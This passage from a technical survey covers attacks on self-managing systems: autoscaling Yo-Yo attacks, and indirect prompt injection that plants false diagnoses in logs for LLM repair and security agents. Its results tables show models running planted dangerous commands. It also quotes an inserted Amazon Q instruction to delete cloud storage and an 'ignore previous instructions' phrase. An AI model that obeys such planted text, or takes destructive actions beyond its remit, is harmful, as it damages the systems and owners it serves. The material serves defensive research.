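Guirguis and colleagues then attacked a real Linux web server, using four other machines to generate the traffic. Their controller measured the server's memory use. A burst of 800 requests made the server thrash for more than 200 seconds, and a second burst, sent after the server had recovered, had the same effect. With $K$ at 0.01, the potency was 8.

The controller in this test acted on fresh measurements. When the researchers made it act on older measurements, the potency rose, passing 18 at a delay of about 60 seconds. During the delay, the controller keeps admitting customers to a server that is already overloaded. Real systems have such delays because they average their measurements over time or collect them on a different machine. Modern autoscalers have them too. *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) notes that the standard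 Kubernetes autoscaler's behaviour depends on how often it samples its measurements and how long its control loop takes.

Guirguis and colleagues give two reasons why the potency was 8, far below 100. Linux kills some of the server's work to protect itself against severe thrashing. The model does not account for this, so they used moderate loads that would not trigger it. Their traffic generator also could not open new connections while more than 1,024 requests were waiting, so it slowed down just when the server was busiest. They regard the measured values as lower bounds.

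That is fair for a system that cannot safely abandon work, such as a database, which has to undo half-finished transactions and so may take longer to recover. For a simple web server, the protection in Linux applies in practice, so the model's figure is too pessimistic.

Their test server was also unusually exposed, because it started a new thread for every request the controller admitted. Other servers, such as Apache, keep a fixed number of threads and make further requests wait. Guirguis and colleagues agree that this limit weakens the attack. However, a limit set for the heaviest requests leaves the server underused when most requests are light. If the manager adjusts the limit instead, an attacker can alternate heavy and light requests to keep the limit moving between extremes.

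Buffering, in which the server queues excess requests instead of refusing them, works well if the average load, including the attack, is within the server's capacity. Customers then have to wait, which may be acceptable for someone browsing the shop, but in an online auction a late bid is worthless, and erratic delays may be what the attacker wanted. Long waits can also make other programs time out, so the customer's request fails anyway.

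### The Yo-Yo attack

A manager that autoscales can add servers during a flood of requests instead of turning users away, and Amazon recommends autoscaling as a defence against such attacks. However, the owner pays for the servers that handle the attacker's requests. An attack meant to run up this bill is called economic denial of sustainability. *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) describes it as a threat to a system's economic viability rather than its uptime, and uses "denial of wallet" for attacks on cloud functions, which are small programs that the owner pays for each time they run.

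*DDoS attack on cloud auto-scaling mechanisms* (Bremler-Barr, Brosh and Sides, 2017) describes the Yo-Yo attack, which both disrupts a service and costs its owner money. Many engineers had assumed that autoscaling left only the expense. The attacker sends heavy traffic until the autoscaler has added machines, stops until it has removed them, and then starts again. Customers get poor service while the new machines are starting, and the owner then pays for those machines to stand idle. The attacker can tell which phase the autoscaler is in by sending a few requests and timing the responses.

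Sides had worked out the costs in a master's thesis, *DDoS and Cloud Auto-Scaling Mechanism*, written under the surname Cohen Gadol (2016). Its example is a medium-sized online shop with ten machines and 10,000 requests a minute, to which an attacker adds 20,000. The autoscaler waits one minute before it acts, and a new machine takes two minutes to start. Removing machines takes equally long.

A steady flood overloads the shop for three minutes. After that, the shop runs well, using 20 extra machines for as long as the flood lasts. In the Yo-Yo attack, the attacker alternates between sending traffic for three minutes and pausing for three, and so sends half as much. The shop still pays for almost 17 extra machines on average, and its machines carry three times their normal load during half of every cycle.

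These figures are for an autoscaler that orders all the machines it needs at once, as the Kubernetes scaling rule does. An autoscaler that adds one machine at a time is harmed less, with about ten extra machines on average and 30 per cent extra load. In the first case, the attacker stops as soon as the new machines arrive, so they never relieve a burst, whereas machines added one by one start helping during the burst. Faster adaptation is a weakness here, though it was a defence for the admission controller. But slow scaling is a poor general remedy because, at three minutes per machine, the shop would need an hour to add the 20 it needs for a steady flood or an equally large rush of real customers.

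An attacker who wants only one kind of damage can improve on the basic attack. Bursts slightly shorter than the autoscaler's waiting time never trigger it, so the shop gets no extra machines and stays overloaded for most of the attack. To run up a larger bill, the attacker starts with one long burst, then sends short ones just often enough to stop the autoscaler from removing machines. In Cohen Gadol's example, this costs the shop as much as a steady flood would, but the attacker sends half the traffic. Both variants need more exact timing.

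Cohen Gadol tried the basic attack on Amazon's cloud with a small test server, and the number of machines and the response times followed the predicted pattern. Errors continued for a while after the bursts stopped, possibly because customers' programs were still retrying failed requests.

The thesis recommends adding machines early and removing them slowly. Slow removal gives the attacker fewer chances to hit the shop when it has too few machines, but the owner pays for idle machines after every peak, including genuine ones. A fixed limit on the number of machines caps the bill, but if the shop needs 30 machines and the limit is 20, the attacker has brought back the overload that autoscaling was meant to prevent.

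### Kubernetes under the same attack

Kubernetes can start an extra copy of a program in under 30 seconds, but Ben David and Bremler-Barr (2021), in *Kubernetes Autoscaling*, found that this speed only partly protects against such attacks. The copies run on virtual machines, and when these are full, Kubernetes has to add more machines, which takes about two minutes. It also waits about five minutes before it removes surplus copies and another ten before it removes the empty machines, which the owner is still paying for.

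The two researchers attacked a test cluster on Google's cloud with 20 times its normal traffic, for 10 minutes in every 30. They compared this with a steady flood of the same strength and with a Yo-Yo attack on virtual machines without Kubernetes.

| Relative to normal operation | Steady flood, Kubernetes | Yo-Yo, Kubernetes | Yo-Yo, virtual machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack traffic | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
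| Average extra machines | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Average extra response time | 0.75 | 1.15 | 1.66 |

The Yo-Yo attack on Kubernetes did about 70 per cent of the flood's economic damage with a third of the traffic, and it slowed the service more. Fast-starting copies reduced the delay for customers but did not save the owner any money.

### Disturbances that do not subside

An operator looking at any single burst would find little wrong. The requests are real, the server is overloaded, and the manager's response is authorised and, at that moment, warranted. Guirguis and colleagues observe that the disturbances are much like those of normal operation "except that they do not subside". A flash crowd, a sudden rush of real customers, may cause the same swing once or twice, but an attacker causes it again each time the system recovers.

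Detecting these attacks requires records detailed enough to show short bursts. A graph of hourly averages can hide a one-second burst and show only a server that is slightly slow for no apparent reason. Looking for suspicious addresses does not help much either, because the attacker can send each burst from different hijacked computers.

Ben David and Bremler-Barr built a detector that uses the repetition. It measures response time, processor load, the number of program copies and the number of machines, and calculates five statistics for each, such as the mean and the maximum. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, then uses these statistics to classify the load as an attack or as regular. The detector caught every attack in the test set. About one alarm in nine was false, and overall accuracy was 94 or 95 per cent.

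This is weak evidence that it would work in practice. The researchers acknowledge that they had only 21 attack samples and no data from a production cluster. Their attacks were at least 15 times as strong as normal traffic, while the regular load never exceeded seven times normal traffic and never switched on and off. A detector could have done well on this test merely by separating heavy loads from lighter ones. The proposed detector also needs at least three cycles, so at 30 minutes per cycle the shop would have been under attack for an hour and a half before the first result.

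In *Exploiting Kubernetes Autoscaling for Economic Denial of Sustainability*, Chamberlain, Zheng and colleagues (2025) consider a strictly regular Yo-Yo attack easy to detect and expect capable attackers to avoid it. They tested a less predictable version on TeaStore, a simulated online shop that researchers use for experiments. Their attacker sent a two-minute burst of traffic whenever the shop was using at least five units of computing power and had begun to scale down.

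The results depended heavily on when real customers arrived. When they arrived in random bursts, an attack at 20 times the normal traffic raised the shop's average use from 4.2 units to 11.0. When they arrived at a steady average rate, the same attack raised it only from 4.3 to 7.1. In a third pattern, with eight minutes of customers followed by two minutes without any, the shop never reached five units and the attacker never started.

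Stronger attacks were often less efficient, as in the admission-control example. With steady customers and billing by the minute, an attack at five times normal traffic made the shop use more extra computing power per unit of traffic than one at 20 times. But small differences in these tests mean little. In one comparison, the shop's peak use was lower during the weakest attack than without any attack.

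The damage also depended on how the cloud provider billed. Charging by a rolling hourly average smoothed out the bursts, so the strongest attack on the shop with bursty customers raised the bill by 28 per cent instead of 163 per cent. But providers set the billing method, so the shop's owner can get this protection only by choosing a provider that bills this way.

As a defence, Chamberlain and colleagues made the autoscaler's timing unpredictable by having it skip each scaling decision with probability one half. Without an attack, this cut the shop's charges to 90.6 per cent of the usual amount, and the shop dropped hardly any requests. The charges were also lower under the two weaker attacks, but about 1 per cent higher under the strongest.

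The saving seems to have come from scaling less often in general, since the attacks became slightly more effective. An attack at ten times normal traffic added 1.3 units under standard scaling and 1.7 under random scaling. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept, and they tested it only with customers arriving at a steady average rate. In a sudden rush, an autoscaler that skips half its decisions would keep some customers waiting for new servers.

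Two designs are meant to keep attack traffic from influencing the scaling at all. *SPARK* (2026) combines demand forecasts with a network traffic filter, so that the autoscaler adds capacity only for requests that appear legitimate. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) uses machine learning to recognise requests that scan a website for hidden directories, and diverts them to decoy servers that do not scale. During an attack it also lowers the maximum number of real web server copies from five to one to save money, so anyone who can trigger the classifier can cut the website's maximum capacity by four-fifths.

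## Attacks through false information and altered goals

In the autoscaling attacks, the load was real and the manager measured it correctly. An attacker can also change the manager's goals or plant false information in the telemetry it uses to diagnose problems.

### An altered policy

Chess and colleagues compared two ways of stealing data. In the first, an intruder hides a back door in a conventional system to email a file to a certain address at a certain time. The leak ends if the address stops working or a network gateway blocks the message. In the second, the intruder adds a policy to an autonomic system requiring it to deliver the file at regular intervals. The manager treats a blocked message as an obstacle to its goal and uses every resource it has to deliver the file. The shop's manager might try another address, send the file through a partner's connection or start a new server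 outside the blocked part of the network. The intruder doesn't need to foresee the obstacle, because the shop's own planning software finds a way around it.

If the intruder can instead alter only the code that does the shop's ordinary work, the policy remains intact, and the manager will typically block the transmission because the policy forbids it. Chess and colleagues expected the same result if the intruder altered only the manager's record of its current tasks. They concluded that autonomic systems could be harder to subvert than conventional ones, which contain no explicit statement of what their code may do. This conclusion assumes that nobody can tamper with the policy and that all outgoing data passes through the manager's controls. A shop whose web servers can open connections by themselves has less protection.

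Language-model agents take many of their goals from written instructions, so an attacker can change the goals by changing the instructions. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) cites a case in which an attacker inserted instructions into the code-editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The inserted instructions were to delete cloud storage, shut down servers and remove user accounts.

### Strangers' words in a trusted log

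An attacker who cannot reach the policy or the instructions can try to mislead the manager about the state of the system. In 2003, Chess and colleagues called protection against false information "a mostly unsolved problem". They expected autonomic systems at first to rely only on sources that a person had declared trustworthy.

That rule is of limited use for logs, because a log from a trusted machine may include text that a stranger typed. The shop's own web server is as trustworthy a source as the manager has, and it records failed requests accurately. But if a visitor searches for a product that doesn't exist, the search text may end up in the log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to".

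Such text cannot affect the Kubernetes scaling rule, which uses only numbers. But a language-model agent reads the log to find out what went wrong, and may accept a sentence planted by an attacker as the explanation. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to influence a model's behaviour by planting text in material the model will read.

### A false diagnosis

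Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, showed that an outsider can use this route to make a repair agent damage the system it maintains. Their attacker has no privileged access and does not know which agent or model the target uses. The target needs only such an agent, a public interface such as a website, and at least one kind of telemetry record that includes visitor input.

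The attacker sends requests that fail and leave a short planted text in the records of these failures. This text gives a plausible but wrong cause for the errors and recommends a matching repair that would weaken the system, for example by replacing a program with an older version that has a known security hole. In ordinary prompt injection, the attacker tries to give the agent a different task, but here the agent keeps its task and the planted text offers an easy way to complete it. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking", after the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that earn a reward without doing what their designers wanted.

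In the shop, the attack would pass through the control loop as follows. The manager detects a real, sudden rise in failed requests, and an alert starts the repair agent. The agent searches the logs for a cause and finds an entry that attributes the errors to the latest version of the database software. It plans a rollback to the previous version, then performs it or recommends it to an engineer. The policy permits rollbacks, and the manager performs them often, but this one is unwarranted because the attacker, not the database software, caused the errors. The attacker also produced the log entry, so it matches the errors.

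Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail one run on a simulated social network. The agent first examined network errors, dropped data and memory use. At its fifth step, it read the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It then concluded that the web server was out of date and proposed upgrading it from a software source that the attacker had named. It added the server's exact version number, which the planted text had not mentioned. This accurate detail could make the diagnosis more convincing to an engineer who has to approve the repair.

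### The 180 trials

The researchers tested two agent designs on AIOpsLab, a set of test applications for repair agents. ReAct alternates between reasoning and action, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can take past failures into account. They ran each design on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three applications to look after and three different repairs that the attacker wanted the agent to make. This gave 36 combinations, and they ran each one five times.

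An attack counted as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another language model made this comparison, and the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. On average, 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
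| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable version 93%, add the attacker's software source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The strongest pairing, Flash with GPT-4.1, still accepted the false diagnosis in 37 of its 45 runs (82.2 per cent). The paper's failure analysis lists 20 failed runs, but an average of 90 per cent implies 18, so the percentages may be off by about a point.

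The hotel application was the hardest target because an outsider could influence only its records of requested web addresses, and encoding those addresses garbled the planted text. The attacker did not need to plant much. In the online shop, 92 per cent of the attacks succeeded, although about 18 requests produced only one planted record on average.

Generic prompt injections never produced the attacker's repair. The researchers tried ten standard ones, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, three times each in the easiest setting. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others. The agents were therefore suspicious of text that tried to give them orders, but much less suspicious of text that answered the question they were investigating.

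Programs that detect prompt injection had a similar weakness. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a detector from academic research, detected 15 per cent of them. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

The attack does not depend on an alert. When the strongest pairing inspected the applications on a schedule, the attacker succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

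Some features of the trials favoured the attacker. The applications had no real fault, so the only alternative to the planted explanation was the correct conclusion that someone was sending bad requests. The experiments also did not measure how often an engineer would approve the harmful repair. The test bed also limits which agents researchers can try. *SREGym* (2026), a rival benchmark, criticises AIOpsLab for passing every action through a ReAct-style controller, which forces researchers to adapt agents with other designs.

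A reader of *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) doubted that the attack would work on commercial platforms, because they normalise telemetry before using it. The trials included no commercial platform, so the question remains open. But normalisation may change a record's format without changing the visitor's words, and the attack usually worked in the hotel application even with garbled text.

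### Tests on models from 2026

Pasquini and colleagues first released their work in August 2025, and the models they tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o, so newer models might resist better still. In April 2026, Shah tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models acted as debugging assistants for Amazon's cloud and read logs and error reports that contained planted commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could do damage.

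Shah tested each model on 32 planted texts, five times per text, and also gave the models ten harmless texts. Shah repeated the tests after telling the models to report findings without carrying out repairs.

| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran one on harmless texts | Ran the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
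| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet never ran the planted command, but the planted texts still seem to have affected it. It ran another dangerous command in 19.4 per cent of the runs on planted texts and in none of the 50 runs on harmless texts. Claude Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless texts as on planted ones, so some of its risky behaviour occurred without an attack.

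Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address the command would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a live system. Devstral justified running another planted command on the grounds that the solution was documented in the logs.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which allows a rough comparison. It ran Shah's planted commands about half the time, but accepted the false diagnoses of Pasquini and colleagues in 96 per cent of runs. Shah counted only exact copies of a command, while Pasquini and colleagues counted any equivalent repair and tailored their text to the application and to errors that the attacker had caused. The low figures for the two Claude models are encouraging, but they may not carry over to a tailored diagnosis or to models released since April.

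Telling the agent only to report was very effective for every model except Llama. But a self-healing system can then only advise on repairs, not make them, and Shah did not measure whether the false explanation still appeared in the agents' reports. The cloud companies' filters helped little. Microsoft's detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both detected the same texts without the surrounding log entries.

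### Hiding an attack from the manager

False information can also cause a manager to do nothing. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied a language model that reads security logs for human analysts. A single request can contain both an attempted break-in and text that gives a harmless explanation for it, and the server logs both.

Each test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and 120 synthetic attack records. A direct order to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. A false claim that security staff had already approved the record worked in 68 per cent of cases. When the researchers marked the log text as untrusted data and told the model not to treat it as instructions, the rate fell to 15 per cent.

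Summaries were more vulnerable. One type of planted text faked the end of the log and added a verdict of "benign". In 96 per cent of cases, the model's summary left out the attack, played it down or called it harmless. Restricting the model to prepared sentences cut this to 38 per cent. A manager that works from such summaries would have no reason to start a repair or isolate a machine.

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92 per cent of the time, but they failed in every classification test on the real model. Results can thus go out of date quickly, and a defence tested only against last year's attacks may seem more effective than it is.

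### AIOpsShield

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. It relies on the regular structure of telemetry, since most log entries are fixed sentences with gaps that the software fills in.

Before the agent goes into service, a program sends requests containing a harmless marker to every part of the application it can find. It then searches the telemetry for the marker, which shows where outsiders can insert text. A language model writes a template for each kind of record that contains the marker, and the program checks that the template works. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one user name appears in forty errors. Engineers can read the original records.

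AIOpsShield produced 228 templates for the three applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. They also tested whether the missing text made the agent less effective, using 12 tasks with real faults and no attacker. Flash with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and in 17 with it.

The attack test favoured the defence, because the program that found the places to protect was adapted from the one that planted the false diagnoses. A different attacker might find a place the program missed. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely if the owner prepares carefully, since the owner can read the application's source code and most attackers cannot.

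The owner of a self-managing system, though, would have to repeat this preparation each time the software changes. AIOpsShield assumes that the owner can list all the application's possible telemetry before deployment, but the shop's manager installs and rolls back software, and each release may write new kinds of log entry.

The researchers acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure that a template can capture, and that templates may contain mistakes, so they recommend having people check the templates. They also acknowledge that AIOpsShield cannot stop an attacker who corrupts the agent's tools or other sources of information.

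There is little evidence that AIOpsShield only slightly impairs the agent's performance. The 12 test tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor typed. The agent failed five of the tasks in every run even without the defence, so those tasks could not show whether the defence made it perform worse. AIOpsShield might do more harm when a fault does depend on a visitor's text. For example, if the shop's checkout crashed whenever a surname contained an apostrophe, the defence might hide the clue that the agent needed.

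Shah's recommendations leave the text in place and limit what the agent can do after reading it. The agent could read telemetry freely, would need a person's approval to change anything, and could not alter access rights at all. These limits would reduce the harm from many false diagnoses that a filter had missed, provided the person approving the change does not believe them too.

### Defenders that learn from counts

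Removing text does not protect a manager that reads only numbers. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) studied a program that used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to learn to defend a network. They tested it on a ten-machine network where an intruder who controlled compromised machines tried to steal a valuable file.

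The defender received counts of events on each machine, such as file transfers, web requests and failed connections. It could isolate a machine or move it to a decoy network containing fake files. It received a higher reward for trapping the intruder in the decoy network than for isolating the intruder's machine, and it lost points for disturbing uncompromised machines. When the intruder used only well-known methods, the defender trained with the best of three learning algorithms learned to let the intruder steal a fake file.

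The researchers then had the intruder also do things that ordinary users do. With the same algorithm and settings, the defender failed to learn a workable strategy, and the intruder stole the real file most of the time. The deception corrupted the defender's training, much as an attacker might gradually corrupt a learned baseline. The experiment is an illustration with one algorithm on one small network. Molina-Markham and colleagues also outlined an attack in which the intruder works out which counts would mislead the defender most and which actions would probably produce them, but they left a full study of it for later.

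Some earlier research assumed that attackers could edit a defender's observations directly. Molina-Markham and colleagues consider this unrealistic because cryptography can protect records from alteration. But cryptography does not help against their deceptive intruder, because every count is accurate. It does not prevent the false diagnoses either, because the server did receive the requests it logged.

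A companion paper, *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021), argues that engineers should train and test such defenders on many different networks and attackers, including attackers who target the defender itself, since a defender that has met only one kind of opponent has learned to handle only that kind.

In *WIP: Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, Burbano analyses mathematically how far an attacker who has already compromised part of the defending agent can steer the system's defences. Burbano aims to identify the components that would give an attacker the greatest advantage, so that owners can protect those first. Pasquini and colleagues describe the attacker in this line of research as able to create or change logs and alerts at will, whereas their own attacker can only send requests from outside.

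Studies that assume an intruder is already inside the network are therefore relevant to how much damage can follow the first break-in, but provide little information about how it happens. Once inside, the intruder can use the defence against its owner. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe attackers who alter telemetry so that automated defences overreact or mistake harmless behaviour for an attack. An intruder on one of the shop's ten web servers could try to make the manager isolate the other nine.

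## Anomaly detection and the problem of false alarms

Before the shop's manager can isolate a web server, a program has to detect that the server is behaving strangely. One method, signature detection, looks for patterns from known attacks, such as a particular command in a web request, so it misses any attack that nobody has described yet. An anomaly detector instead builds a baseline from a period of ordinary operation, scores new behaviour by how far it departs from that baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

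Engineers have built baselines from very different kinds of data, including the requests a single program makes to its operating system and the messages that pass between all the parts of an application.

### Sequences of system calls

A program must go through the operating system to open a file or send data, and each request it makes is a system call. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) used the order of these calls to define a program's normal behaviour. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

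Suppose a program normally makes these eight calls: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use.) The baseline lists which calls have appeared one, two and three places after each call.

| Call | One place later | Two places later | Three places later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
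| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | |

Now the program runs again, and its fourth call is open instead of mmap. Four pairs in the new run are missing from the table:

- open, with another open three places later
- read, with open two places later
- open, with another open immediately after it
- open, with getrlimit two places later

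A run of $L$ calls, checked $k$ places ahead, contains $k(L-(k+1)/2)$ pairs. Here that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the run scores 4/18, or 22 per cent.

Forrest and colleagues tried this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent it 112 test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but a baseline of only about 1,500 entries. In a shorter run they plotted, almost no new patterns appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Checking a running program against a baseline this small and stable takes little computation.

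With sequences of 11 calls, six successful attack runs against sendmail scored between 0.3 and 5.3 per cent. A harmless mistake, in which two mailboxes forwarded their mail to each other in a loop, scored 2.3 per cent. Two of the attack runs scored lower, so no threshold could have caught every attack without also raising an alarm about the loop.

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's account. It also ignores the details of each call. If an intruder made the shop's backup program send the database to a different address, the sequence of calls might not change.

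The baseline also depends on how engineers collect it. *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji) describes either exercising as many of a program's functions as possible or recording the program in live use. A live record fits the site better, but it leaves out anything that did not happen during the recording and may include an attack.

### Models of telemetry

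For measurements such as load or response time, the simplest baseline is an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the values usually vary. If the shop normally receives 200 requests a second at eight on a Friday evening, with a standard deviation of 20, then 300 requests a second is (300 − 200)/20 = 5 standard deviations above normal, and a detector with a threshold of 3 standard deviations would raise an alarm.

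Learned models compare measurements with a prediction instead of an average. A neural network forecasts the next values of many measurements from their recent values, and the forecast error is the anomaly score. This can reveal unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own, such as high processor load with few orders.

Other learned detectors use a provenance graph, a record of which program started which and what files and network connections each one used. The model learns to predict the type of link between two items, and an item whose links it predicts badly gets a high anomaly score.

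The choice of model affects how early alarms come and how often they are false. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (2026) compared several models on production data from IBM's cloud, where most anomalies are brief and irregular. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, detected anomalies early but raised more false alarms when the data were noisy. An improved version of an older design, which reads measurements in sequence and keeps a running memory of them, balanced early detection against false alarms more steadily.

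The threshold matters as much as the model. A common rule is to set it at the highest score the detector gave during a harmless trial period. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) point out in *Where the Numbers Come From* that if the trial produced $N$ scores and later harmless behaviour follows the same pattern, each new harmless item has a probability of $1/(N+1)$ of scoring above them all, or one in a thousand with 999 scores. The amount of trial data therefore determines the false-alarm rate, without the owner choosing it. In one of their tests, using only a sample of a day's trial data raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464, with the same model and test.

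*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reports that when detectors scored near or below zero on a production cloud, the cause was often unstable calibration rather than an inability to detect the anomalies.

### Messages between components

Some attacks leave every program and measurement looking normal. *Architecture-Based Self-Protecting Software Systems* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of an employee who logs in to an emergency response system with a valid password and edits a web address. The simulation component then fetches the live locations of staff. Nothing crashes and the load hardly changes, but the simulation component has contacted the component that tracks people, which it does not normally do.

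Yuan's detector, ARMOUR, therefore builds its baseline from the messages between components. It does not need their source code.

1. It logs the sender, receiver and start and end times of each message.
2. It groups the messages by the user action during which they occurred, such as a request for a simulation. When several people use the system at once, a message can belong to several groups.
3. For each type of user action, it finds the sequences of messages that occur in at least a tenth of the groups. The share of groups that contain a sequence is its support.
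4. When a new message arrives, it looks for known sequences that lead from a user action in progress to that message. It notes the highest support, $s_i$, for each of the $m$ actions in progress, or 0.05 if no sequence fits.

The anomaly score is then

$$L = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-s_i)\right]^{1/m}$$

and ARMOUR raises an alarm at 0.9 or above.

Suppose 80 per cent of payments in the shop involve a message to the payment service and then one to the order database. During a single payment, the message to the database scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A message to the payroll system fits no known sequence and scores 0.95. If three payments were in progress, the product of the payroll message's three scores would be 0.95³ = 0.86, below the threshold. Taking the cube root restores 0.95, so a busy period does not hide the attack. But an improper message to the order database can still escape detection if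 another customer is paying at the same time.

Yuan tested ARMOUR on a real emergency deployment system with 10 to 100 simulated users and two attacks, one by the dishonest employee and one by an intruder who typed database commands into a web form. Over eight runs, ARMOUR caught 70 to 79 per cent of the hostile messages, and 87.5 to 100 per cent of its alarms were real. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.014 per cent. In the run with the most false alarms, it caught 14 of 19 hostile messages and wrongly flagged 2 of about 14,400 harmless ones.

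ARMOUR learned from logs that already contained attacks, which is useful because few owners have attack-free logs of a live system. It also caught 67 to 83 per cent of the messages from an attack absent from its training. But it relies on attacks being rare. When Yuan raised the attack rate from 0.27 to 1 per cent, the share of hostile messages that ARMOUR caught fell from 71 to 15 per cent, and to 3 per cent at an attack rate of 5 per cent, because the attacks had become common enough to enter the baseline. Yuan expects other defences to recognise such frequent attacks as floods, but an attack rate of 1 per cent is far below that of a flood.

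The low false-alarm rate should also be treated with some caution, because the same simulated users produced the training and test data. The tests therefore included little harmless behaviour that was new to ARMOUR.

### Twenty hostile events in a million

Even a very low false-alarm rate can be too high, because almost everything a detector examines is harmless. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions.

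Suppose a detector flags 99 per cent of the hostile records and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 20 true alarms (0.99 × 20 = 19.8) and 1,000 false ones (0.001 × 999,980). The probability that an alarm is real follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$P(I\mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

Here $I$ means that a record comes from an intrusion and $A$ that it causes an alarm. The result is 19.8/1,019.8, or about 2 per cent. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.002 per cent, fifty times lower.

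| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 66% |

Detecting more of the hostile records does little to make alarms more reliable. If a detector caught all 20 hostile records in a million, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, only 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The absence of an alarm also provides little information, because a detector that never raised one would classify 99.998 per cent of the records correctly.

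Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. A self-managing system, by contrast, keeps acting on alarms however often they are wrong. If the shop's manager isolated a machine at every alarm, the detector in this example would cause 1,000 needless isolations a day.

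The share of real alarms in Yuan's results also depends on how common attacks were. Across the eight runs, 143 of 146 alarms were real, and ARMOUR wrongly flagged 3 of about 111,300 harmless messages, or 0.0027 per cent. But about one message in 580 was hostile, compared with one record in 50,000 in Axelsson's installation. With the same detection and false-alarm rates there, ARMOUR would raise about 15 true alarms a day and 27 false ones.

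These numbers depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson also tried grouping the records in tens, which cuts 1,000 false alarms a day to 100 but leaves the share of real alarms at 2 per cent. Grouping the alarms can save much more work. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, ran a detector called Nodlink on a cloud server that criminals had taken over to mine cryptocurrency. Nodlink raised about 67,000 alarms, well over half of them false. Many concerned the same program, which had started repeatedly, and the alarms came from only 433 distinct items. An analyst could check that many, though 321 of them were harmless.

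### Unusual does not mean hostile

Axelsson's calculation applies to any detector that tries to separate hostile from harmless behaviour. An anomaly detector separates unusual from usual behaviour, which is a different task. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), where they asked why machine learning had found so little practical use in intrusion detection.

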